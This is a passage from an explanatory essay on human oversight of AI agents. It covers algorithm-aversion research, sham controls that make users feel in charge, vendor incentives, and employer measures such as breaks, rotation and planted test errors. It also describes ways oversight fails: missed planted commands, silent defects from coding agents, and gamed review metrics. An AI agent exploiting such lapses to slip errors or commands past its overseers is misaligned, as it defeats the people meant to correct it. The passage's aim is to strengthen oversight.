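Some designs, most clearly placebo settings, make people feel more in control without changing the outcome. A related but more defensible design comes from research on why people reject useful algorithms. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people often turn to human advice after seeing an AI adviser make a mistake, even if the AI usually does better.

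Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that giving people a little control over an imperfect algorithm's forecasts can overcome their reluctance to use it. In forecasting tasks with money at stake, participants chose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. How far they could modify a forecast made little difference. Those who could modify forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

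These adjustments were real, but people seem to have wanted some control without caring much how much they got. If felt control works the same way, a tiny adjustment could make an overseer feel nearly as much in charge as a large one. Dietvorst and colleagues studied which forecasts people chose and how satisfied they were, but did not test whether felt control matched real control.

If an agent books better trips than its user would, such designs can benefit the user, for example when a slider that moves the departure by an hour persuades them to accept the trips. But overseers also use their sense of control to decide other things, such as whether to connect a bank account or skip the evening check, and the vendor may hold them responsible for whatever follows. A participant who overrates their influence on a forecast takes on none of these risks.

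Vendors also have a commercial incentive to favour the feeling of control over real control. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A vendor that used satisfaction ratings to guide product changes could easily remove the friction that had helped people catch mistakes.

A sham control is indefensible if someone might need it in an emergency. A user could lose their inbox because a stop button does nothing, whereas a fake slider on a social media feed wastes only a few seconds. Controls that allow only small adjustments are acceptable if they work and the interface states their limits, for example "You can move the departure by up to an hour. The agent chooses the airline." Dietvorst and colleagues' participants knew how little they could change and still preferred the adjustable algorithm, so vendors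 probably don't need to exaggerate how much control users have to attract them.

### What employers can change

A better approval prompt won't do much for an employee who has to clear 400 of them in a morning. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose measures for organisations as well as for software developers. Their position paper draws on research into automation but doesn't test the measures.

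Employers could limit fatigue by enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and splitting the supervision of long or risky jobs into shifts. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Participants in the planted-command study caught a smaller share of the commands late in their sessions, which gives some support to breaks, although tiredness may not have been the reason.

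Other designs protect overseers' skill. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task without AI occasionally, and to learn what kinds of error to expect. This takes working hours, but the coding-agent study gives a reason to do it. Better programmers fixed more silent defects, while people with more experience of AI agents did not.

They also propose training people to notice when their own attention is slipping, the measure most directly aimed at felt control. In the same study, people's ratings of their own thoroughness predicted success better than their confidence did, so asking "Did you check this as carefully as you usually do?" may be more useful than asking "Are you sure it's right?"

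Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop output targets that penalize careful review. Having someone else approve the work means paying a second person, but it would help when the person who needs the work is facing a deadline and is tempted to approve it unread.

Finally, employers could monitor the oversight. They could look for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, overseers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and failures to catch errors planted as tests. Any of these signs could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Fewer refusals might mean that the overseer has stopped reading or that the agent has improved, and planted errors help employers tell which.

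Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. An employee judged on review time can leave a prompt open while doing something else, and one judged on caught errors can refuse every action. Counting the wanted actions that people block would expose the blanket refusals but not the inflated review times.

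Breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors have an advantage over most changes to the screen because they don't rely on the overseer's judgement at the moment it is failing. But most of them need an employer to arrange them. The Lisbon traveller is the agent's user, its overseer and the person who wants the booking finished, with no colleague to take the next shift. For this traveller, the nearest thing to a break may be leaving non-refundable purchases until the next morning.
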